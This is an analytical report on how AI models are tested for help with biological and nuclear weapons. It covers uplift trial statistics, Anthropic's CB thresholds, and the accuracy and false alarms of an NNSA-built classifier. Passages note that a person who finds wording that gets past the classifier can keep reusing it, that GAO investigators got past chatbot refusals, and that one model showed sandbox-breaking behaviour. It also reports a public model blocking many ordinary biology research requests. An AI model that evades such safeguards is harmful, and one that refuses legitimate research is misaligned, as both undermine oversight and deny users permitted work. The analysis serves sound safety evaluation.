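Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference the researchers assumed. The actual rates were so low that the trial had a poor chance of detecting a smaller effect.

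Suppose that the control group's 6.6% was the true unaided rate, *p*₀, and that AI truly doubled it, so that *p*₁ was 13.2%. With *n*₀ = 76 and *n*₁ = 77, the standard error of the measured difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

SE = √[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀ + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁] ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 percentage points. In an ordinary two-sided test, the measured difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, about 9.4 points, to count as significant. But the true difference is only 6.6 points, or 1.37 standard errors. Using the normal distribution as an approximation, the measured difference would reach 9.4 points about 28% of the time.

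The trial would therefore have missed a real doubling about seven times in ten. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI and so requires weaker evidence. By the same approximation, that test would detect a doubling about 39% of the time. The researchers calculated 36% for a doubling of the odds, which here is slightly less than a doubling of the rate. A trial with a two-sided test would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this trial had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

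The trial is much better evidence against very large effects. The 95% interval for the ratio on the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so a fivefold increase due to mid-2025 models is hard to reconcile with the data, at least for novices working under these conditions.

A company that wants proof of harm before it acts can cite this interval as a reason not to act, while one that follows Kaplan's rule can cite it as a reason to act, because the trial didn't rule out a doubling. When successes are this rare, a company's choice of who bears the burden of proof may determine its decision before anyone collects data.

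### Why novices beat experts on paper

Zhang and colleagues published their study in the same month. They tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks that could be done at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the coding and long problem-solving tasks. Each was assigned to work either with or without AI and usually did one task.

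Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems, novices averaged 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it. Experts had taken four of the eight question sets without AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three of those four.

That comparison somewhat overstates the novices' ability. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some of the novices also had experience testing language models. Most importantly, models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them. A novice could often have done better by copying the model's answer than by thinking about it, so the study shows that the novices had access to expert-level answers without showing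 that they had become experts.

AI made a large difference here but little in the laboratory. Newer models don't explain the gap, because both studies used models from around the same time. Safeguards don't either, because Hong and colleagues had the filters removed, which should have favoured their AI group. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the interval for accuracy starts at 2.63, just above the 2.62 where the interval for a typical laboratory task ends. That comparison is only rough, since the two ratios measure different things.

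The most likely explanation is that the model can do all of a written task but only part of a laboratory one. Graders of a written test mark an answer that the model can produce, whereas graders of laboratory work look at living cells. In the laboratory, the participant has to carry out the model's advice by hand, notice when something looks wrong and describe it well enough to get useful help. Experts had also written the test questions in the right technical terms, so the questions contained much of the diagnosis that a novice in the laboratory has to make alone.

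The scoring also matters because each correct answer raised the average in the written study, while participants in the laboratory study had to complete three tasks to count as a success. AI seems to have helped with growing cells, but this hardly changed the number of successes because most people failed at assembling DNA or producing the virus.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also have struggled to get useful answers from the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to judge a cell culture. But participants who uploaded more images or used the models more were no more likely to grow cells successfully.

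Together, the two studies support Danzig's distinction. They leave out the people whom written advice should help most, those with good laboratory skills but no specialist knowledge of viruses. OpenAI's biologists were closer to this description and gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, but that difference could have been due to chance.

### What Anthropic's 2026 judgements rest on

No laboratory trial of novices has yet appeared for a model released in 2026. The main public evidence about current models comes from the developers' own reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, applies two thresholds:

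- CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 covers new weapons. A model reaches it if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic judges in the card's summary that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 and could "meaningfully help" someone with basic training make a known weapon. Anthropic is more tentative in the detailed section, where it writes that nobody can be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" less capable models as having passed it. The judgement is therefore closer to Kaplan's "can't rule it out" than to a measured result.

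Three exercises with people contributed to the assessment. In the first, experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0, no better than textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Such wide disagreement among so few raters shows that the result depends heavily on who does the rating.

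In the second trial, five biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled in using AI models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease, a harmless proxy for designing a weapon. Graders could not reliably tell the work of the plant disease specialists from that of the general microbiologists, so the model seems to have made up for much of the difference in specialist knowledge. But all five biologists had much more than the basic training that CB-1 describes.

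Seven of the nine participants in that exercise said the task would have been impossible without the model, but such opinions are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group. In the laboratory trial, the people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while the people who had it became less convinced that it was helping. The trial's results were more consistent with the view of the people who had AI.

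In the third exercise, scientific fellows at Anthropic tried to design a new or enhanced agent. Raters considered the plans only marginally feasible because of serious gaps in the practical details. The fellows also found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers.

Anthropic reports no unaided group for any of these exercises, and none of them directly tested whether someone with basic training could make a known weapon. The more direct evidence for CB-1 comes from automated tests of the model alone. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, on which Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On an updated version of the Virology Capabilities Test, it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. Its score was about twice that of the novices who used mid-2025 models. Current models may therefore be more useful in a laboratory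 than those in the 2025 trial, but the gap between written scores and laboratory results means this can't be assumed.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the card, explains why Anthropic concentrated on experts. The company already treats several of its models as having reached CB-1, so its assessment concerns CB-2. This focus makes sense because Anthropic already has safeguards for CB-1 in place, and another trial with novices wouldn't change its decision. However, the public learns little about how far novices can now get, even though novices far outnumber experts. The reviewers want Anthropic to expand its tests with people and arrange independent assessments.

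Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic shows the individual ratings of the experts' scenarios but does not describe the scenarios. It has released only a redacted version of its broader assessment from August, *Risk Report* (2026). Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because publishing a plan that experts consider feasible would be reckless. But to judge the claim of uplift, readers would need the number of people tested, their training and the scores of a control group, and publishing those would reveal much less.

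In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict for Opus 5 in July, and for Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 22 September. The case against Mythos 5.1 crossing the threshold is that it had few original ideas and made mistakes that took expertise to catch. Such mistakes may matter most for novices, because red-teamers who couldn't challenge the model tended to carry its errors forward.

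Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its card on another 16-hour exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that its model fell short of CB-2.

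Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but objected that nobody outside the company knows which result would have changed it. This matters because a developer that doesn't state the failing score in advance can describe every modest rise as too small, including the one that finally makes a difference. The 15-day estimate is also a problem because nobody did the unaided work it describes.

### Is the information public anyway?

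Developers can defend their models by arguing, as lawyers for *The Progressive* did, that the information is already public. OpenAI made a version of this argument in its 2024 report, saying that information about making biological threats was fairly easy to get without AI.

Critics reply, as the government did in 1979, that finding and sorting public facts takes skill. Nobody had measured this then, but there is now some evidence. In the written study, the control group had the whole public internet and plenty of time, yet averaged 0.051 on the virology test, against 0.277 for people with AI. If public information were as useful as information already found and sorted, the two groups should have scored about the same.

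Zhang and colleagues conclude that more people can now get hold of rare knowledge with which they could attempt serious harm. Their study supports the claim about knowledge. The laboratory trial gives the developers some support on the attempt itself, because participants with only public sources completed the core sequence about as often as those using AI. The models' answers were much more valuable when the task was to answer questions than when people had to use the answers to make something.

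The experts' ratings also count against the defence. On Anthropic's scale, a model that only repeated textbooks would score 0. One chemist gave Mythos 5.1 a 0, but the biologists' median was 2. A model can earn a 2 by saving a specialist time and explaining a neighbouring field, without revealing any secrets.

Anthropic does not rely on the claim when it decides what to release. It gives only vetted organisations access to the model described in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the older Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Many of the blocked requests must come from ordinary researchers asking about published science. Anthropic says it has cut biology blocks by about 40% since the previous version without weakening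 the protection.

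## Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge

The public evidence on AI help with nuclear weapons consists mainly of exam-style questions, accounts of experts questioning models, and accuracy figures for a filter that looks for suspicious conversations. It includes no trial comparable to the published trials of AI help with biology, which have involved several hundred people in total.

### Exam questions and expert probing

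OpenAI published one of the more detailed accounts in December 2024, in its system card for the model o1. Experts had probed the model for help with nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI had also given it multiple-choice questions, including 222 on nuclear engineering and 87 that called for expert knowledge. OpenAI acknowledged that a full assessment would need the Department of Energy's involvement.

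Multiple-choice scores are most informative when they are low. A model that fails an ordinary nuclear engineering exam is unlikely to guide anyone through something harder. A high score is ambiguous because reactor operators and students need much of the same knowledge, so it may only show that the model has a good knowledge of civilian nuclear engineering. Anthropic similarly uses most of its tests for other dangers to rule a capability out. When a model passes one, the company concludes only that the test can no longer rule that capability out.

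The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier. The question writer has already worked out what to ask, which the Livermore designers found hard, and the right answer is among the options. If each question has four options, a model that guesses at random will score about 25%.

Small question sets also can't detect small improvements. If a model would answer 80% of such questions correctly in the long run, the usual margin of error is about 5 percentage points on 222 questions and about 8 on 87. A new model could beat an old one by several points on the smaller set through luck.

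The most serious limit is secrecy. Question writers without clearance have to check their answers in public sources, so their tests leave out whatever the government has kept secret. Such tests can't show whether a model could work out some of the secret parts, the ability that would matter most to a weapon designer without classified access.

Experts who probe a model can learn more about what it knows than an exam can show, because they can ask follow-up questions and notice when an answer is nearly right. But experts ask better questions than beginners, so they may also get better answers. Like an exam writer, an expert without clearance can't check the secret parts. As with other red-teaming, there is no control group to show how much of the information a search engine would have supplied.

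### Why nobody has published a nuclear uplift trial

An AI company could not by itself run the most obvious trial, which would give physics graduates a version of the Livermore task, let half of them use an AI model, and have weapon designers judge the results. In the United States, anyone who did well would be creating Restricted Data, so the participants would need clearances and a guarded place to work. The judges would need computer codes that only weapons laboratories have.

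Such a trial would also be slow. The Livermore design took three person-years, or one for each designer. At one person-year per participant, a trial with two groups of 100 would take 200 person-years. The 2026 laboratory trial in Boston would have taken about 12 person-years if all 153 participants had attended every session.

A partial test would be much easier. Researchers could give novices harmless, unclassified tasks that use some of the same general skills, such as solving problems in reactor physics or finding a fault in an ordinary industrial machine. OpenAI argues that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". This is true, and it explains the lack of a full nuclear trial, but not the lack of a partial one. Public studies of biological weapons development are also partial. The Boston researchers used a harmless virus and skipped most of what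 a real attacker would have to do.

A better reason for putting biology first is that a small group's main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is probably getting fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply. A company that can afford only one large trial will learn more about the danger from its model by studying a weapon whose materials are easier to get.

The government could run a full trial in secret and publish only the two success rates. But an attacker would still learn from those rates which model was worth using, and the public would again have to trust the institution that ran the test.

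### Anthropic's arrangement with the nuclear agency

The government has the secrets and experts needed for such tests, and it has used them to test Anthropic's models since 2024. Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile, red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment. Anthropic's account of the work dates the partnership from April 2024, but its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives February 2024. The formal agreement may date from February and the start of testing from April.

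These testers can compare a model's answers with classified information, which was not possible with OpenAI's question sets. But the public learns almost nothing from these comparisons. Anthropic wrote in the same card that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and does not publish the NNSA's results. The agency gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance", so the people at Anthropic who decide whether to release a model see less of the nuclear evidence than the government's testers do.

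Nor does the published account mention a control group, so the testing may not have measured uplift.

The partnership's main public product is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic announced it in August 2025 and described how the two sides built it:

1. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it.
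2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, using examples from the NNSA. This let the two sides test the classifier without the agency revealing secrets or the company handing over its users' conversations.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

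In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, so 96.2% of all its labels were correct. Anthropic doesn't say whether it had already used these prompts to adjust the classifier. If it had, the classifier would probably do somewhat worse on new prompts.

They also measure a safeguard rather than the model's knowledge. A classifier could catch every suspicious conversation, or miss a few, regardless of how much the model knows.

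The classifier's 5.2% miss rate on concerning prompts is also hard to translate into a risk. A serious weapons effort would involve many conversations, and their chances of escaping detection aren't independent, because a person who finds wording that gets through can keep using it. If each conversation did have an independent 5.2% chance, the classifier would miss both of two conversations only about 1 time in 370. Artificial prompts also may not resemble the questions of someone who is trying to hide their purpose.

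### What zero false alarms can hide

The value of a test with no false alarms depends on how many harmless prompts it included. Anthropic did not give that number in its announcement, though its percentages allow an estimate.

All the errors were concerning prompts that the tool missed. These made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, so about 73% of all prompts (3.8/5.2) were concerning. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 prompts. If there were about 300, only about 80 were harmless.

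The classifier raised no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, but its false-alarm rate could still be fairly high. If the rate were *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 80 prompts would be (1 − *f*)⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3.7%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore can't rule out that the classifier wrongly flags up to about 3.7% of harmless nuclear conversations.

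Whether 3.7% is tolerable depends on how common real attempts are. Let *b* be the share of conversations that are real attempts and *d* the share of those that the classifier detects. The share of flagged conversations that are real attempts is then

*db* / [*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude's users have a million conversations about nuclear subjects and that 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. If the classifier detects 94.8% of these attempts, it catches about 95. The number of false alarms varies much more.

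| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real attempts caught | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | 95 | 0.3% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

All four rates are consistent with the published test. At the highest rate, a reviewer would read about 390 flagged conversations for each real attempt. Anthropic would have needed to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to show that the rate was below 0.01%.

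The overall accuracy of 96.2% doesn't apply to real traffic either, because nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. In the example above, a program that labelled every conversation harmless would be 99.99% accurate without detecting any concerning ones.

Even reporters who knew the classifier could make two kinds of error confused them. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first gave the 5.2% as the share of harmless conversations, such as those of nuclear engineering students, that the classifier wrongly flagged. Axios later corrected it to the share of harmful conversations that the classifier missed.

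When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic, it did raise false alarms. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic had suggested, based on the artificial prompts, that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational or research discussions, but the harmless prompts had not represented everything that users ask about.

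Anthropic handled them with a second check, which summarises several flagged conversations together and correctly identified the discussions as harmless. If such a check cleared 99% of the 37,000 false alarms in the table's worst case and kept all the real attempts, about one in five of the remaining flags would be real. But the company has not published how many false alarms there were, what share of them the second check cleared, or whether it also cleared any real attempts.

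The classifier also flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test because nobody wrote those prompts to suit the classifier. However, the red-teamers weren't trying to get past it, as a real attacker might.

The company planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. A shared filter would make it less likely that someone refused by one company could get help from another. But the companies would all miss the same harmful requests, and the filter could not protect a model that users run on their own computers.

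### Nuclear risk in the developers' frameworks

According to an excerpt in which OpenAI lists its tracked categories, the beta version of its Preparedness Framework put chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats in one category. In April 2025, OpenAI split that category. It kept biological and chemical weapons among the risks it measures for each major release, and moved nuclear and radiological ones to a list for further research.

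OpenAI gave three reasons. Basic information about nuclear weapons is public, but the knowledge needed to make a working one is extensive and classified. There are also large physical barriers, such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment. Finally, the subject can't be fully studied outside a classified setting.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, the relevant capability must be measurable, and the outcome must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The outcome must also be one that people could not already bring about with existing tools, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI doesn't say which criteria nuclear risk fails. Severity is almost certainly not one of them, and OpenAI's stated reasons mostly concern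 measurement and, to a lesser extent, plausibility.

The second criterion has a practical purpose, because a company can't set a threshold for a risk it can't measure. But it also lets a company drop a risk from its list for lack of a way to measure it, even if the danger hasn't changed. OpenAI continued to block high-risk requests about building weapons and to test whether its models refused them. These tests don't show what a model could do for someone who got past the refusal, as GAO's investigators did with four chatbots in 2026.

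OpenAI also had some of the contacts that a classified assessment would need. In January 2025 it agreed to provide its models to about 15,000 scientists at US national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore. The agreement covered work on securing nuclear weapons and materials, and Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review how the scientists used the models. Advising government scientists is different from testing what an outsider could learn from a model, but the arrangement suggests that secrecy need not prevent OpenAI and the laboratories from working together.

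The gap is clearest in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with a California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. The framework includes nuclear weapons in one of its four risk categories, but the two upper tiers of that category mention only biological and chemical threats. A model that greatly helped people make nuclear weapons, but gave no help with biological or chemical threats, would fit neither tier. OpenAI repeats its reasons from 2025 and says it will keep working on nuclear risks with national security experts.

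When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity but did not mention nuclear risk. The overview only summarizes a longer system card, so someone may still have assessed that risk.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In February 2026, its lower weapons threshold still included nuclear weapons, although the company relied on the NNSA for the testing. By May, the evaluations that Anthropic listed under its policy for Claude Opus 4.8 covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misaligned behaviour. The September card for Mythos 5.1 reports chemical and biological evaluations and has no nuclear section. Anthropic gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of the areas restricted in the public version. Perhaps the company sees no point in a threshold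 for something that only the government can test. The NNSA's work may also be continuing out of public view.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under a single threshold. Nuclear risk is therefore formally in scope, but a judgment about whether a model has reached the threshold may rest almost entirely on biology. The UK government's AI Security Institute has published weapons work mainly on chemistry and biology. In November 2024 its American counterpart set up a task force with the Energy Department and other agencies to test models for national security risks, including nuclear ones. It is not known to have published any nuclear results.

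When a developer announces that a new model is below its weapons threshold, the announcement usually either doesn't cover nuclear weapons or covers them without published evidence.

### Does AI matter for nuclear proliferation?

Some experts doubt that there is much for such tests to find. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, criticised the classifier in an interview with *Wired* in October 2025. She argued that if the NNSA probed a model that had never been trained on sensitive nuclear data, a reassuring result would show only that the model lacked the data, not that the testers had asked the right questions. A classifier built on such a result and on common nuclear knowledge would, in her view, be a poor safeguard. She also objected that the announcement encouraged people to believe chatbots had nuclear abilities that nobody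 had demonstrated, and she worried about giving loosely regulated companies access to sensitive government information.

Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, is meant to prepare for future risks. Such preparation is sensible, but the reply doesn't address whether today's models are dangerous or whether the testers' questions were thorough.

Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists took a position between them. He wasn't very worried about current models in most cases, but he thought some caution was justified now because nobody could know what models would be able to do in five years. He also wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which danger it had in mind. That request seems right, because a filter designed to stop a lone amateur might not stop a government's physicists, who would ask narrow technical questions that look like ordinary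 research.

Khlaaf's argument is stronger as a caution about interpreting negative results than as a reason to expect no danger, because a system might be able to work out secrets without access to secret data. The Livermore designers did so from the open literature, if the laboratory's verdict was right. The disagreement depends largely on whether a language model can reason in the same way or help a person do so. The NNSA's testers may know how well Claude can do this, but outsiders don't.

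Academics disagree about whether better technical help would change how many states acquire nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog think it might. They expect language models to do the work of some of the skilled people a weapons programme needs, and in support they cite, among other works, a 2025 chapter by Jeffrey Kaplow and Ryan Musto, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Nuclear Weapons*. They think models will become useful to weapon builders even if no company intends it, because companies train models to be good at mathematics, coding and science in general.

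Montgomery was doubtful because states have often failed to absorb new technology, as Khan's customers failed to do with their centrifuges. Allison and Herzog answer that those cases involved specialised hardware, whereas commercial AI is widespread and most states already have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the army's drone operations.

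The comparison is good evidence that civilian skill with a technology can transfer quickly to military use. But the drone racers already knew how to fly drones, whereas being good at using chatbots doesn't mean knowing how to run an enrichment plant. The laboratory trial in biology also found little benefit when novices had to turn a chatbot's advice into physical work. Montgomery's evidence predates such chatbots, so it can't settle the question either.

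### Proliferators against detectors

Allison and Herzog also built a mathematical model of a race between technology that helps states hide a weapons programme and technology that helps others find it. They say the model is not meant to predict the future, but it is worth examining because its results look like forecasts and it shows which facts a real forecast would need.

The model gives each side a score. *P* is the proliferators' ability to avoid detection, which starts at 20, and *D* is the world's ability to detect them, which starts at 50. The proliferators' lead is

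*A* = *P* − *D*

so it starts at −30. *P* rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while *D* rises in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. In the basic version, it gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 in year 7. The chance that the world detects a secret programme is

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + *e*^(0.4*A*))

This is close to 100% when the detectors are well ahead, 55% when the two sides are level, and close to 10% when the proliferators are well ahead. States start secret programmes at an average rate of one every 20 years.

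The three main scenarios differ only in how fast *P* grows.

| Scenario | Assumed doubling time for *P* | Year in which *P* overtakes *D* | Expected undetected attempts in 10 years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 6.3 | 0.17 | 16% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 4.4 | 0.26 | 23% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.1 | 0.40 | 33% |

A simple calculation almost reproduces these results. The chance of detection is nearly 100% until *P* overtakes *D*, then soon falls almost to its 10% minimum. The expected number of undetected attempts is therefore roughly 0.05 × 0.9 × the number of years that *P* is ahead, which gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40. The results depend almost entirely on when *P* overtakes *D*, which depends on the starting scores and growth rates that Allison and Herzog chose.

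Evidence supports some of their inputs. They support the rate of 0.05 a year by assuming that each of ten technically advanced states has a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme, and then check it against history. The world has uncovered four serious secret efforts since 1991, or about 0.11 a year, but two of these began before 1991, and leaving them out gives 0.06. The check is reasonable, but it rests on two to four cases and can't include any programme that nobody has found.

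The growth rates have much weaker support. The 36-month figure matches the spread of technologies such as 3D printing. The 25-month figure is the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3, and also roughly matches the pace at which computer chips have improved. The seven-month figure is how long some general AI abilities have been taking to double. None of these measures how well anyone can build or hide a nuclear programme. The model assumes that this ability grows as fast as AI does, which Montgomery disputes.

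The starting scores are also a matter of judgement. Allison and Herzog say they chose the 0.4 in the detection formula to match the international inspectors' target of a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. But at the starting gap of 30 points, the formula gives a chance of more than 99.99%, which falls to 90% only when the detectors' lead shrinks to about five points. The starting scores therefore imply that almost any secret programme would be caught today. That is a strong assumption, because inspectors largely missed Iraq's programme before 1991, although they have better tools and wider powers now.

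Allison and Herzog then suppose that governments invest heavily in detection, raising *D* by 12 points in year 1 and by 10 more in each of years 3 and 6. In the Limited AI scenario, this cuts the expected number of undetected attempts by 98%, almost to zero. They explain that the detectors would now stay ahead, and in their calculations they treat the crossing as never happening.

*P* does overtake *D*, though, about four months after the simulation ends. *D* stops at 82, while *P* is still climbing towards 120 and passes 82 in year 10.3. The investment delays the crossing by about four years. If the simulation ran for 15 years with no further upgrades, the reduction would be about half instead of 98%. Four years might be very valuable, and governments might use them to improve detection again, but this is a much less striking result.

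In the Transformative AI scenario, the same investment barely helps, because *P* still overtakes *D* in the second year. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI advances that fast, governments would do better to control the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting weapons. That conclusion follows from their numbers, but a lower ceiling for *P* or larger jumps in *D* could reverse it.

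The paper's most alarming figure is a 76% chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years, from a version of the Transformative AI scenario in which states become up to four times as likely to start a secret programme once they see that they would probably not be caught. This added assumption raises the expected number of undetected attempts from 0.40 to 1.44, and so accounts for 72% of the total. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that they base it on plausibility rather than precedent. Many advanced states have chosen not to build weapons for reasons that have little to do with being caught, which suggests that a fourfold increase may be too high.

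Above all, they recommend raising the minimum chance of detection and reducing states' incentives to try. They claim that raising the minimum from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their own formula doesn't support this. Once the proliferators are well ahead, the higher minimum cuts the chance that an attempt goes undetected from 90% to 85%, so the risk would fall by only about 6%.

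The model also assumes that every undetected attempt succeeds. By Hymans's count, at least half of the weapons projects that states have launched since 1970 failed, many of them for reasons other than discovery. If half of the undetected attempts failed, the expected number of new nuclear states would be half the model's estimate. AI might reduce that failure rate by helping a weak programme solve its technical problems, which would be uplift in the ordinary sense. The model can't represent this effect because it measures proliferators' ability only by how well they hide.

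## How the tests compare

Only one published uplift trial has a nuclear part. Staff at Amazon and a contractor, Nemesys Insights, ran it on an unreleased AI model and reported it in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Participants in the nuclear part wrote plans for obtaining fissile material and taking it across a border, so no published trial has tested AI help with designing or building a nuclear weapon.

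The table sets this trial beside the main earlier cases, including Aum Shinrikyo's programme, which was not a test.

| Case | Subjects | Information allowed | Help allowed | Outcome | Judge | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union Carbide centrifuges, early 1960s | Up to 15 staff of a nuclear contractor | An existing design | Government money | Connected, working machines | Whether they ran | None |
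| Nth Country Experiment, 1964–67 | 3 physicists with new doctorates | Unclassified sources | Calculations and experiments, on written request | Design on paper | The laboratory that ran it | None |
| Princeton student, 1976 | 1 undergraduate | Public sources, calls to companies | An adviser who gave no secrets | Sketch on paper | The adviser | None |
| *Progressive* article, 1979 | 1 journalist | Public sources, interviews | None known | Written explanation | Government experts, in court | None |
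| Aum Shinrikyo, about 1990–95 | Cult members, some with science degrees | No limit | At least $300 million in assets | Real attacks | The results | None |
| BACUS, 1999–2000 | Unknown number, no weapons background | No secret weapons information | Equipment on open sale | Harmless bacteria | The agency that ran it | None |
| GAO purchases, 2007–22 | Investigators with invented companies | No stated limit | Public money | Licence or sale | GAO | None |
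| RAND, 2024 | 12 teams of three | Internet, with or without AI | Teammates | Attack plan | Experts | 4 teams without AI |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Internet, with or without AI | None | Written answers | Graders | Half without AI |
| Nuclear agency's tests of Claude, from 2024 | Agency staff | AI and classified information | Their own expertise | The model's answers | The same agency | None published |
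| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 people per group | Internet, with or without AI | None known | Written plan | Anthropic | A group without AI |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Internet, with or without AI | Equipped laboratory | Laboratory tasks | Staff who didn't know who had AI | 76 people without AI |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Internet, with or without AI | None | Answers and code | Benchmark scoring | Tasks without AI |
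| Amazon, 2026, nuclear part | 135 people with little or no nuclear training | Search engine, with or without AI | Facilitators | Plan to get and move material | Experts who didn't know who had AI | 89 plans without AI |
| GAO chatbot test, 2026 | Investigators | Four chatbots, outside sources | Their own experience | Attack plans | GAO and experts | None |

Nearly all the nuclear tests involved only work on paper or a computer. The exceptions are the centrifuge trial and the device that the weapons laboratories built for Senator Biden without nuclear material, and professionals did the work in both. No published test has had beginners make or repair anything for a nuclear weapon.

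Tests of AI help have seldom included physical work either. Apart from the Boston trial by Hong and colleagues, the Amazon paper's survey of earlier studies lists only two laboratory pilots, with eight and ten participants.

Unlike the earlier cases, the trials since 2024 have had control groups, but have been much shorter than the Livermore experiment. Participants in the Boston trial could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory, about a twelfth of the person-year that each Livermore designer spent on average.

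The subjects' different skill levels also make the results hard to combine. The Livermore designers had doctorates in physics, whereas most participants in the AI trials were students or other novices. So we don't know how much AI would help people like the Livermore designers, or how far people like the Boston volunteers would get with a weapon design. The Princeton student's design is the closest evidence we have on the second question, but nobody checked whether the device would have worked.

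### Models that change and control groups that cheat

Even a well-run trial measures volunteers doing a substitute task with one version of a model. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run such trials about what makes the results hard to interpret. The team had approached 53 people, and only one of the 16 interviewed worked for an AI company. The interviews show which problems researchers run into, but not how much each one distorts a result.

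A model can change during a trial. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests, and the researcher could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at the same point in their work, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If people start on different dates, some will have had a better model than others.

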